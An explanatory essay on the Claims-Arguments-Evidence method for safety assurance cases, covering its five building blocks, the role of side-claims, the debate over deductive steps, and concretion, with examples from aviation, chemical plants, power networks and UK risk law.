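# The five building blocks of Claims-Arguments-Evidence: decomposition, substitution, concretion, calculation and evidence incorporation

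## Claims, arguments, evidence and the five types of step

An assurance case is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system has some critical property in a stated use. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, most regulations and guidelines for critical systems require such a document. Developers write it to satisfy themselves that the system is fit for use, and then to persuade the assessors who decide whether to allow its deployment.

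Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is one of two widely used methods for writing assurance cases; the other is the Goal Structuring Notation, from the University of York. CAE came from Adelard, a London firm with ties to City University. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), who worked at both, proposed building CAE arguments from five types of standard step.

An assurance case differs from older practice in making its argument explicit. Safety standards mostly specify the evidence that developers must produce. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs but gives no explicit rationale for its methods, as Rushby observes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). Long experience can take the place of a rationale while new systems resemble old ones, but when a system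 differs from its predecessors, someone has to write down why the evidence is enough.

### Why no test settles whether a system is safe

A failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of its type. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate that the aircraft of one modern type make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rate of such failures can be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. To demonstrate the required rate by testing alone, a manufacturer would therefore need about 10⁹ hours of testing, which would take around 115,000 years with one copy of the system,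 or more than a century with a thousand copies tested at once.

Time is only part of the difficulty, because testers cannot observe safety directly. They can measure what percentage of objects a car's vision system identifies correctly, but safety is a property of the whole vehicle in traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, treat connecting these two kinds of property as a central task of an assurance case. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether a component is safe in isolation, since that depends on where it operates.

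Regulators do certify airliners, and the safety record supports their decisions. They can do this because they have other information. Suppose an assessor starts with a subjective probability of 95% that the software contains no critical faults. Under Conservative Bayesian Inference, a method Bloomfield and Rushby cite, *n* failure-free hours of testing then make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. The initial 95% also needs a justification, which developers set out in the assurance case.

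### The parts of a step

A claim is a statement about a system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives examples such as "Unit testing is complete" and "Design personnel are suitably qualified". Evidence is a record of an observation, measurement or analysis that bears on a claim, such as a set of test results or a hardware reliability report. An argument is the reasoning that leads to a claim from evidence or from other claims. Practitioners also use "argument" for the whole structure, from the evidence to the final conclusion, and call a single link in it an argument step.

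Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a small example that they take from a tutorial by Michael Holloway of NASA. A teenager named Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a case for the claim "Tim is a safe driver". That is the top claim, the one the whole case exists to establish. Holloway supports it with four others:

- Tim has satisfied all legal requirements for driving.
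- Tim has not been in an accident.
- Tim has a reputation for driving safely.
- Nothing is going on in Tim's life that might make him drive less safely than usual.

In this step, "Tim is a safe driver" is the parent claim and the four statements are its subclaims. These labels are relative to the step, so "Tim has satisfied all legal requirements" is a subclaim here but becomes the parent claim in the next step down, where the father might look at Tim's licence. Without a claim attached to it, the licence would be data rather than evidence.

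All five types of step are variants of one generic block, which Rushby draws as a diagram. The parent claim is at the top, with a node naming the argument below it and the subclaims below that. Arrows run from the subclaims up through the argument node to the parent claim. The side-claim, drawn to one side, is a premise that states the conditions under which the subclaims establish the parent claim. Older texts, including Rushby's, use the term "side-warrant". The block also includes a justification, which explains in prose why the step holds. In steps at the bottom of a case, evidence replaces the subclaims.

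Holloway's step needs a side-claim such as "these four topics cover what matters to safe driving". Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are sufficient. An answer would draw on accident statistics and risk factors for young male drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists develop that material separately, as what they call a theory, and have the justification cite it.

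*Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) describes a tool that checks how authors connect the nodes of a case. The tool lets a claim connect only to an argument node. Each argument supports exactly one claim, and each claim rests on exactly one argument. The same subclaim or item of evidence may support several arguments, so the diagram need not be a tree. By contrast, Adelard's general description of CAE makes the argument node optional, so an author may link a supporting claim directly to its parent when the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it.

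The layout comes from the model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed in the 1950s, in which grounds support a claim through a warrant, and backing supports the warrant. Bishop and colleagues equate CAE's claims with Toulmin's claims, its evidence with his grounds, and its arguments with his warrant and backing combined. Rushby calls Toulmin's continuing influence on the field unfortunate. Toulmin was thinking of disputes in areas such as ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not agree on premises. Rushby thinks the model gives up the separation of reasoning from subject matter that makes logic useful.

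### The five types

The definitions below follow Netkachova and colleagues, and most of the examples are Rushby's.

- Decomposition splits some aspect of a claim into parts and makes a subclaim about each: a program raises no runtime exceptions because none of its components raises any.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object or property with a claim about an equivalent one: a property shown for a model also holds for the real system, because the two match in the respects that matter.
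- Concretion gives a vague part of a claim a definite meaning: "the system is secure" becomes "the system is secure against these named threats".
- Calculation, or proof, derives a claim from other claims by computing or proving it: average retrieval time follows from the cache's speed, the memory's speed and the probability that the data is in the cache.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to a claim that it directly supports: a test log supports "the team ran every planned test and all of them passed".

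These definitions have barely changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives nearly the same five blocks in nearly the same words, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, still count "just 5 kinds", although other work has added blocks.

### Where the five types came from

By 2014 many industries were writing explicit, claim-based safety justifications. Netkachova and colleagues complain of "lots of different styles with different expressiveness", which made it hard to compare cases or give the diagrams a rigorous meaning. Rushby describes one such problem in the Goal Structuring Notation, which lets an author connect a goal to its subgoals without stating a strategy, on the assumption that the reasoning is obvious. Two readers may then assume different reasons without finding out that they differ.

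Bloomfield and Netkachova write in the abstract of their 2014 paper that they derived the blocks from "an empirical analysis of the real case structures". In the 2015 companion paper, Netkachova and colleagues report that they reviewed a "wide range" of cases from defence, medicine, finance and the nuclear industry while developing the blocks, and that the set could capture "most of what was being expressed".

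This review is weak evidence. Neither the abstract nor the companion paper gives the number of cases, how the group chose them, or how it decided which type a step belonged to. "Most" implies exceptions, which the companion paper does not describe. The people who devised the types also judged how well they fitted, during development, so the review was not an independent test. The companion paper's three authors all held posts at Adelard, which sells ASCE, the software that their block tool extends. The review makes it easy to believe that the five types are common in real cases, but it could hardly settle whether they are enough without an account of the steps that did not fit.

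The early reports of use come from the same group. By 2015 Netkachova and colleagues had applied the blocks to draft guidance for the International Atomic Energy Agency, to templates for arguments about statistical testing in an EU project, and to a master's course at City University. They conclude that the experience "has shown the utility of the building blocks", but they report no measurements.

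Rushby's account, written in the same year from outside Adelard, is favourable. It presents the blocks as a codification of many years' experience with CAE and credits Adelard with analysing them carefully, in some cases with formal models. Adelard had published examples of decomposition by component, architecture, property, environment, function, mode, configuration and phase of life. Rushby notes that hazards were missing, although splitting a safety claim hazard by hazard is one of the most common ways to structure such an argument. Rushby suggests that Adelard may have regarded hazards as part of the environment. Splitting by hazard is still decomposition, so the omission does not call for a sixth type, but it is odd in a scheme drawn from real cases.

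### Why so short a list

A second reason for keeping to five types came later and was not based on the survey of cases. From 2020 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they argued that developers would be less "bewildered by choice" if they had only five basic blocks to choose from. In their 2022 report, they called the problem the "bewilderment of choice" and attributed it to free-form arguments, in which a step can have any shape and any kind of justification.

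One selling point of assurance cases was that developers could choose their own techniques for showing that a system is safe, instead of following those prescribed by a standard. But this freedom means that an author who has written down a claim must decide what goes underneath it. Netkachova and colleagues wanted to replace the open question of what to do next with an easier one, "which block is best to use?" To help authors answer it, they drew a "helping hand", a picture of a hand with hints and questions on it. The position of a claim in the case narrows the options further. In the typical case that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, concretion comes near the top, substitution links the claims above to the implementation below, and evidence incorporation comes at the bottom, with decomposition or calculation wherever the argument has to branch. The chosen block then determines what else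 the author must supply. For example, an author who decomposes a safety claim by hazard also needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete.

The five types of step can also help reviewers. A defeater is a specific doubt about one point in an argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that having five types makes it feasible to list the likely defeaters for each type and work through the list wherever that type appears. Software can do part of the review by confirming that a case is connected, that it has a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or a marked assumption.

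All of this is a design argument, and the paper presents it as one when it "contend[s]" that the restrictions simplify the construction of a case. The argument is plausible, but the restrictions only move some of the choices to a later step. Someone writing a case who chooses decomposition must still decide what to decompose by, and Adelard's examples offer eight options, not counting hazards.

The list can be this short partly because arguments in Assurance 2.0 have a narrower scope than those in many earlier cases. Hazard analysis, formal verification and the theory behind a testing method are kept in separate documents that specialists write and review, and the argument only cites them. Bloomfield and Rushby write that an argument with "rather limited scope" can take "a rather restricted form". They would cut down a case like Holloway's for Tim, which works some of the material on young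 drivers into the argument itself. The survey behind the 2014 paper covered existing cases, including some with a good deal of technical reasoning inside the argument. Five types might be enough for the narrower arguments of Assurance 2.0 but too few for cases like these.

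## What makes a step sound: the side-claim

In Bloomfield and Rushby's smallest example of a reasoning step, developers want to use the results of random tests as evidence, so they first have to establish a parent claim about the testing itself:

- C: The overall test process is trustworthy.

They offer three subclaims for it:

- S₁: The test oracle is trustworthy. (The oracle is whatever decides if a test has passed.)
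- S₂: The test procedure is trustworthy.
- S₃: The tested software is the actual software.

Bloomfield and Rushby write "sound" where these claims have "trustworthy", but arguments can also be sound, in a different sense.

All three subclaims could be true and the tests could still mislead, for instance if the testers chose inputs unlike those the system will meet in use. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side-claim:

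- W: These three conditions are the only threats to the trustworthiness of the test process.

Anyone who accepts W must either treat badly chosen inputs as a fault in the procedure, which S₂ rules out, or explain why those inputs do no harm.

### The formula

Let S stand for S₁, S₂ and S₃ together, and let an arrow stand for "if … then". Bloomfield and Rushby give the relationship between the parts of a step as

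W → (S → C)

In words, if the side-claim holds, then the subclaims together imply the parent claim. Logicians count "if A then B" as false in only one situation, when A is true and B is false. The whole formula is therefore false only when W is true and S → C is false, which means that W and S are true and C is false. A second formula is false in exactly the same situation:

(W and S) → C

So the two are equivalent, and W is logically one more premise. If W is false, the step doesn't establish C, just as it wouldn't if the oracle were faulty.

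Getting from the premises to C takes only two elementary rules. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that authors use no others. Conjunction introduction joins S₁, S₂ and S₃ into S. Modus ponens, the rule that A and "if A then B" together give B, then yields C.

Authors still write W separately because the subclaims are about the oracle, the procedure and the software, while W is about whether those are the right things to examine. W also needs a different kind of support, such as a hazard analysis of testing, whereas a team can check an oracle by running it. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a separate side-claim gives these concerns the attention they need and keeps the main argument simple. The author can support the side-claim with its own argument or mark it as an assumption, and a critic can attack it directly.

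Barrett and colleagues show the benefit in a hypothetical safety case about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The parent claim is that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The subclaims cover incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency protocol. The side-claim is that the developer performs these activities "sequentially and without delay between them". Without it, the subclaims don't imply the seven-day limit. A reviewer who reads the side-claim will probably ask about delays.

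### Valid and sound arguments

A step is deductive if its parent claim must be true whenever its subclaims and side-claim are true. It is inductive if the premises strongly support the parent claim but do not guarantee it. The test example is inductive without W and deductive with it.

"Valid" and "sound" apply to the whole argument. An argument is valid if its steps fit together correctly, whatever the claims mean. Where one step relies on S₃, the argument beneath it must establish exactly S₃, not a similar claim. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a graphical tool largely guarantees this, because both steps refer to the same node in the diagram. Suppose the records show only that the team tested the same source code, built with different compiler settings. The argument is still valid, because S₃ is in the right place in the diagram, but it is unsound because the evidence does not establish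 S₃.

An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are good enough to accept. Those premises include the implication in each step. Bloomfield and Rushby call these implications a priori premises, meaning that reviewers believe them because they have understood the justification, not because they have observed anything. A foolish step that is correctly connected therefore leaves the argument valid. Software will not find the fault because it does not interpret the wording of the claims, so a human reader has to find it.

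Bloomfield and Rushby accept a premise only if its justification is indefeasible, meaning that it addresses every credible doubt that could change the decision. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) illustrates this with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but a reviewer would fault her for not considering that the clock might be broken.

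Barrett and colleagues warn that an argument that follows simple rules of inference can still be circular or use one word in two senses. In the test example, "procedure" might mean the written test plan in S₂ and the actual conduct of the tests in W. The step would look deductive, but nobody would have examined how the team carried out the plan.

### The missing premise

Suppose the author leaves W out. Rushby writes an inductive step as "S suggests C" and argues that some missing premise M would turn it into "M and S imply C". Such a premise always exists, because M can be the conditional S → C. This is also the weakest premise that works, because by the equivalence above, any M that implies C together with S must itself imply S → C.

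A useful M contains more than that. In the test example, it might be "the test inputs resemble the demands the system will meet in use". The author can add this as a premise or weaken the parent claim to "the test process is trustworthy, unless the inputs are unrepresentative". Rushby notes that the two options are logically equivalent. If nobody can imagine a repair, Rushby regards the step as a fallacy. Since the bare conditional is always available, Rushby's argument makes sense only if "repair" means a premise that somebody could plausibly believe.

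An author often suspects a gap without knowing what would fill it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways to record the doubt, and the author should choose one.

- Mark the step as inductive. Their diagrams use a small triangle. It takes no effort, but it gives no hint of what is wrong, and Clarissa, their prototype extension of ASCE, attaches no meaning to it.
- Attach a defeater, such as "the inputs may be unrepresentative", to the argument node, to a subclaim or to both. Someone must then investigate. If the doubt proves unfounded, the explanation stays in the case for later reviewers who may have the same worry.
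- Add a subclaim that something may be missing, and leave it unsupported. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed the wording "something missing here". The step becomes deductive on paper, and the lack of evidence under the new claim is a constant reminder that it is unfinished.

A defeater is the better choice when the author can name the doubt, and the placeholder is better when the author cannot. Adding a subclaim is easy in a decomposition, but some types of step allow only one subclaim, so the author has to put the extra claim in a new step below or above the existing argument. Putting it above leaves most of the existing argument unchanged, but that argument then supports only a weaker version of its original claim.

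Clarissa counts every step as accepted unless someone attaches a defeater, so a step that several reviewers have studied looks the same as one that nobody has read.

### The case for deductive steps

Bloomfield and Rushby want the reasoning steps in a finished case to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Early in development they expect gaps, and a reviewer who asks "what if this happens?" is in effect treating a step as inductive until someone answers.

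One reason for the rule is that nobody can assess a doubt until someone has described it. Rushby argues that an author who knew anything about M would be irresponsible to leave it out, so calling a step inductive means admitting that you know neither what M is nor how much doubt it represents. This goes too far, because an author can have a fair idea of the size of the doubt without knowing M. For example, records might show that 19 out of 20 test campaigns with a good oracle, a good procedure and the right software gave trustworthy results, without showing what went wrong in the twentieth. The author could still make the step deductive by putting the proportion into the parent claim, but the case would then establish something weaker.

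Rushby's argument from the size of real cases is more convincing. No reviewer can take in a large case all at once. If every step is deductive, a reviewer can check separately whether each step's premises imply its parent claim, then check that each claim means the same thing in the step that establishes it and in the step that uses it. At an inductive step, the reviewer has to decide whether the gap between the premises and the parent claim matters. If it doesn't, the author could have called the step deductive. If another part of the case deals with the gap, the reviewer has to find that part and can no longer judge the step alone.

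With deductive steps, authors also know when to stop adding claims. Authors who accept inductive steps tend to add "confidence claims", which are meant to make the step more believable but do not close the gap. Rushby cites a complaint by Hawkins and colleagues that this leads to "voluminous, rambling, ad infinitum arguments". Hawkins and colleagues would move such claims into a separate confidence argument, while Rushby would remove them, because a reviewer of a deductive step only has to decide whether the implication holds. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) also omits a separate confidence argument, on the ground that confidence in a conclusion depends on the justification for the inference and on confidence in the premises.

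There is some sign that requiring side-claims exposes real omissions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team of six used Assurance 2.0 to review a published safety case from Google DeepMind. They listed missing side-warrants among its faults. Two of the reviewers then examined the logic of every element and recorded their objections as defeaters.

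### Is the demand for deductive steps empty?

A sceptic can reply that any step from a subclaim S to a parent claim C becomes deductive if the author adds "if S then C" as the side-claim. For example, the subclaim "the testers worked hard" and the side-claim "if the testers worked hard, the test process is trustworthy" give the parent claim "the test process is trustworthy" by modus ponens, so the argument is valid.

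Rushby answers a version of this objection about hazards. Critics hold that an argument over a list of hazards must be inductive, because nobody can know that the list is complete. Rushby adds a subclaim that these are the only hazards, which makes the step deductive, and insists that this "is not a trick." Reviewers can then question the evidence for that subclaim, such as the method of hazard analysis, its past record and how carefully the team applied it.

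Logic alone cannot distinguish Rushby's subclaim from the sceptic's. Even W in the test example comes close to the bare conditional. Claiming that the three conditions are the only threats means claiming that if the test process is untrustworthy, at least one of S₁, S₂ and S₃ is false. This is equivalent to claiming that if all three are true, the process is trustworthy, which is S → C.

Specialists can support W with general knowledge of how testing goes wrong, which they can gather from other test campaigns without having any opinion about this one. But the bare conditional is true whenever C is true, so an author who already believes C will accept it without further thought. Rushby's reply therefore works for side-claims that someone can investigate independently of the parent claim, but not for those that only restate the step. The rules of Assurance 2.0 leave it to reviewers to notice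 when a side-claim only restates the step.

A stricter approach is possible where the claims are mathematical. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, define a correct step, which they call a goal refinement, as one in which the subgoals together imply the parent goal. They prove that the top goal follows if every step is a refinement and every item of evidence is adequate for its goal. This definition alone would admit the sceptic's conditional as a subgoal. But the paper also defines templates for steps, each with a correctness criterion that a definite procedure must be able to check. A template is valid only if every use of it that meets the criterion is a refinement.

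One of their templates is for model checking, a technique that examines all possible executions of a model. The parent goal is that whenever the model raises an alarm, it later reaches a safe state. There are three subgoals:

- The formal specification correctly expresses this property.
- The checker found no violation of the specification.
- When the checker finds no violation, every execution of the model does satisfy the specification.

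The correctness criterion is that the checker receives the same model the parent goal is about. If it does, every execution satisfies the specification, everything that satisfies the specification has the property, and the parent goal follows.

Here the criterion serves as the side-claim, and the implication is a theorem, so the author does not have to assume it. The criterion is also nearly the same as S₃, "the tested software is the actual software", which Bloomfield and Rushby list as an ordinary subclaim. We would expect this from the formula, since a premise has the same logical force whether it is a subclaim or a side-claim. But Murphy and colleagues can check their criterion mechanically only because a model is precisely defined. No procedure can decide whether three conditions cover every threat to a test campaign. Even in the model-checking example, two of the three subgoals rest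 on expert opinion.

### Can uncertain knowledge support a deductive argument?

The older view was that inductive steps are unavoidable. Rushby's *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* summarises the argument that, because the world is uncertain and our knowledge of it incomplete, we cannot realistically expect complete certainty from each step. Rushby accepts much of this, and concedes in the later lectures that "from a strict viewpoint, all assurance cases must be inductive".

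The reply is that a deductive step can have uncertain premises. A team that doubts W will also doubt C, but it can still be sure that W and S together imply C. Bloomfield and Rushby call this way of reading a case Natural Language Deductivism. It treats the case as a proof whose premises are "reasonable or plausible" instead of certain, and whose conclusion is no more certain than they are. They say the name began as a criticism by Govier, who held that such proofs misrepresent informal argument. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that people use weaker inferences in debates, but they are setting a standard for assurance cases. The reply succeeds on this point, because doubt about the premises does not justify a further gap between the premises and the conclusion.

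Rushby also makes the bolder claim that deductive steps confine all inductive doubt to the places where evidence enters the case. That is true only if every side-claim eventually rests on evidence. But Rushby lets authors use the written justification, instead of a subclaim, to argue that a step is deductive. If the test team defends its choice of three conditions in the justification, the doubt stays in the reasoning step, where reviewers have to judge it.

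Barrett and colleagues use a looser standard, under which a case is sound if its deductive steps are valid and its inductive steps pass a set threshold of probability or credibility. The two standards differ less in practice, because most of the inductive steps in Barrett and colleagues' worked example attach evidence to claims, and Bloomfield and Rushby also apply a threshold to steps of that kind.

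Idealised premises are harder to deal with than uncertain ones. No set of test inputs exactly matches future use, so the premise "the test inputs match the demands in use" is literally false, and a deductive argument with a false premise does not establish its conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls such idealisations and simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" and asks authors to find them and show that they are "true enough" for the decision at hand. In a deductive step, the author can do this by writing the tolerance into the premise, as in "the inputs differ from the demands in use by too little to affect the result". That premise could be true, but someone has to specify how large a difference is acceptable and find evidence that the inputs stay within that limit.

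All this takes work, and the benefit may not justify it. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formalising these arguments improves them enough to be worth the effort, and warns that it could limit their audience. Assurance 2.0 keeps its claims in ordinary language, which partly avoids the problem of a limited audience. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that deductive steps can require additional evidence. They argued on principle that the extra rigour is worthwhile, and in 2020 their plans included evaluation in industrial applications.

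## Concretion: giving a vague claim a definite meaning

Concretion replaces a claim about an abstract property or object with a claim about a more precise one. A reviewer cannot tell whether a step is deductive until its claims have a definite meaning, and the top claim of a case usually lacks one. For example, an engineer, a regulator and a passenger could agree on every fact about an aircraft and still disagree about whether it is "safe".

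Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of "the system shall be correct", which becomes "the system shall satisfy its high-level requirements". A team can work through a requirements document, but nobody can test for correctness in general. The vague claim is the parent claim C, the precise claim is its only subclaim S, and a side-claim W connects them, so the formula is still W → (S → C). Substitution has the same form, and one could call concretion a special case of it.

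Authors usually write the vague claim first, but they infer it from the precise one. Making a claim more precise often narrows it, and a narrow claim may be too weak to establish a broad one.

### What a vague claim leaves open

One of Adelard's sample claims is "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". It names a system and a phase, which is more than many top claims do. Suppose System X is a chemical plant. An author would still have to answer six questions.

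- Which system, and which version? "System X" could be the control software, the plant that the software controls, or the plant together with its operators. The software also changes with every release. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise starting with the whole service. For self-driving cars, that includes roadside sensors and cloud systems as well as the vehicles.
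- Which property? "Safe" might refer to deaths, injuries, pollution or damage to the plant.
- How much of it? "Adequately" needs a number, and the number needs a unit. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. A "demand" can be one cycle of a control program, an hour of operation or a whole mission. If a controller runs ten cycles a second, a probability of 10⁻⁴ per cycle means between three and four failures an hour.
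- In which environment? A shutdown at the end of a normal run is different from a shutdown during a flood or a cyberattack.
- For how long? Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues separate the question of whether a vehicle is trustworthy enough to deploy from the question of whether it will stay trustworthy as threats and surroundings change.
- Judged by whom? The operator, the regulator and the neighbours may have different ideas of what is adequate.

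With the answers filled in, the claim might become: "With release 4.2 of the plant's control software, the probability that a shutdown lets more than a kilogram of chlorine escape beyond the fence is below 10⁻⁵. This holds over the next five years, both for planned shutdowns and for those that follow a power cut. The regulator accepts 10⁻⁵ as adequate." An assessor could check this claim, although it doesn't cover the workers inside the fence.

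The Goal Structuring Notation instead uses context nodes to clarify a claim. In an example Rushby reproduces from its community standard, the top goal is "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", and context nodes point to a definition of the control system, its operating role and a set of tolerability targets. Further down, the argument limits one hazard to a probability of 10⁻⁶ per year and another to 10⁻³. Rushby reports that Patrick Graydon found three interpretations of such nodes. Graydon prefers to read them as definitions, so that a reader replaces "acceptably safe" with the node's content. But an author who defines a term this way does not have to defend the definition. Concretion keeps both the vague and the definite claim in the diagram, and the author has to explain why the definite claim is an adequate replacement.

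### Safe, secure and correct

Rushby suggests replacing "safe" with a claim about the probability of various kinds of loss or failure. "The aircraft is safe" might become "failures that prevent continued flight and landing occur less than once in 10⁹ hours". The bound covers only the losses named in the claim, so a fire that injures passengers on the ground without affecting the aircraft's ability to fly would not count.

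Concretion can turn "secure" into "secure against these threats". In *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability*, Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues (2015) apply it to Nordic32, a reference model of an electricity transmission network with 32 substations. Their top claim is that the network's critical reliability properties are satisfied. They considered this too general to support because cyberattacks can threaten the network in many ways. They therefore narrowed the claim to "under specific design basis attacks", meaning the attacks that the designers undertake to withstand. The side-claim is that these design basis attacks adequately characterise the possible attacks.

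The study analysed only one type of attack, which enters through a substation's firewall, so it does not cover an attacker who bribes an employee. The study acknowledges that its result holds only for the specific set of attacks. The argument therefore depends heavily on the side-claim, which the study proposes to support with scientific papers, insider knowledge and outside experts.

Concretion usually defines "correct" as "meets its requirements", which leaves open whether the requirements are right. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, but investigators had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. In those incidents the software could be correct by this definition and still do the wrong thing. The definition suits a programming team, whose job is to implement the requirements, but passengers also need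 the requirements to be right.

Machine learning offers a similar example. Researchers can sometimes prove that an image classifier is pointwise robust, meaning that small changes to a particular image do not alter its answer. In their work on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that pointwise robustness does not provide evidence that the whole system is robust. It is therefore a poor definition of "robust" in a claim about the whole system. A car encounters fog, glare and unfamiliar objects, which may not resemble small changes to an image already checked.

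### As low as reasonably practicable

Rushby considers concretion particularly relevant where regulators require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase is central to British safety law, where the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

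The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, also publishes rough limits. It regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as generally intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It treats a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the employer has to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

No instrument measures whether a risk is ALARP. Suppose that 20 workers in a factory each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year from a machine, and that a guard would halve this risk for 25 years. The expected number of deaths prevented is 20 × 25 × 1/20,000, or 0.025. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £50,000. A £60,000 guard costs slightly more than that, but not grossly more, so the employer should install it. If the guard cost £5 million, the employer could reasonably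 refuse. The statute doesn't say at what multiple a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so it is unclear whether the employer should install a guard that costs £300,000.

An author could replace "the risk from this machine is ALARP" with a claim in three parts:

- No worker's risk of death exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year.
- The team considered every further precaution on an attached list.
- Each precaution that it rejected would cost more than ten times the value of the harm prevented.

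The side-claim would have to be that the list includes every practicable precaution and that the regulator accepts ten as the multiple. If a £500 guard would make the machine much safer and the employer has not bought it, the risk is not ALARP, even if it is well below the limit.

### Is the precise claim strong enough?

The side-claim of a concretion should state that the precise claim is at least as strong as each meaning that people who rely on the case give to the vague claim. If the regulator takes "the plant is safe" to mean R₁ and the workers take it to mean R₂, the precise claim S has to imply both R₁ and R₂. Similarly, Rushby calls it "critical" in large cases with several authors that those who define a claim and those who use it interpret it the same way.

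The side-claim does more than restate the step, because a reviewer can test it by looking for an outcome that satisfies the precise claim but that someone relying on the case would call a failure. For the chemical plant, one such outcome is a leak that kills three workers without crossing the fence. The author can then extend the precise claim to cover the workers or weaken the parent claim to "the plant is safe for its neighbours". Good outcomes to try can be found in past accidents and complaints, which a reviewer can collect without having any opinion about the plant.

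A precise claim can be stronger than anyone needs, and supporting the extra strength costs money. Developers are therefore tempted to choose a weak definition, especially one that existing data already satisfies.

An electricity network's average availability can hide consumers who never have power. If 99 of 100 consumers always have power and one never does, the average is 99%. The average is a natural choice because an operator can calculate it from a few totals, but in the Nordic32 case, Netkachova and colleagues required 99% availability for each consumer to avoid this problem. They also limited the loss of power to 20% of the nominal value.

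Their definition is much better, but a reviewer can apply the same test again. Each of their simulation runs covers ten years, over which 99% availability allows a consumer more than 36 days without power, possibly all in one winter. The definition also treats a hospital and a holiday cottage alike. They introduced these limitations in a decomposition further down the case, with a side-claim that the critical properties are power and availability to consumers, so a reviewer who checked only the concretion at the top would miss them.

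Sometimes no precise claim can satisfy everybody. Users of a messaging service may take "secure" to mean that nobody else can read their messages, and the police may take it to mean that investigators can read them with a warrant. The author then has to say whose meaning the case adopts.

A concretion can also narrow a claim without anyone recording the restriction. Bloomfield, Bishop and colleagues (2017) describe their work with an unnamed UK safety regulator in *Using an Assurance Case Framework to Develop Security Strategy and Policies*. They turned the regulator's vision, a world where everyone has confidence in "a safe and secure sector", into a claim that people have good reason to believe that cyber-security creates no "unacceptable risks" for the services. This claim is narrower than the vision, because a service with no cyber risk could still kill people through poor maintenance.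 They explain in the text that the new claim interprets only the cyber component of the vision, but their diagram gives the vision itself as the parent claim and shows no side-claim. The next steps do specify whose confidence the claim is about and whether it concerns the present or the future.

Once an author has chosen a definition, the rest of the case has to keep to it. Bloomfield and Rushby have seen many arguments that use words inconsistently, and they are exploring the use of language models to rewrite claims more uniformly. Such a tool might detect that two steps use "safe" differently, but it could not determine which harms the neighbours care about.

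### The value judgement in a definition

Deciding that 99% availability is enough is a value judgement, and neither a simulation of the Nordic32 network nor any other evidence can settle it. A survey could show what consumers expect, and hospital records could show what happens to people during power cuts. But someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable to leave a household without power for 36 days in ten years if preventing this would raise everyone's bills. Once the figure is in a definition, the steps below it look like ordinary engineering, and a reader who sees that the network achieved 99% may not ask who chose the number.

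This is the main objection to concretion. The side-claim partly answers it, because what people mean by a word is a factual question. That answer works for "secure" when everyone means protection against the same attacks, but not for "acceptable" or "reasonably practicable", which are about what people ought to accept. A survey only measures what they do accept. In the regulator's case, neither the concretion nor the steps just below it define "unacceptable", and a published AI safety case similarly leaves "severe harm" undefined.

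Defenders of concretion can reply that whoever signs the approval would otherwise make the same judgement without writing it down. Concretion puts the judgement in the diagram, where a reviewer can find it and attach a defeater. Experience with Nordic32 gives this some support. Netkachova and colleagues report that the case led them to question how they had justified their choice of attacks and to review other sources. However, they were reviewing their own work, and which attacks are plausible is mostly a factual question.

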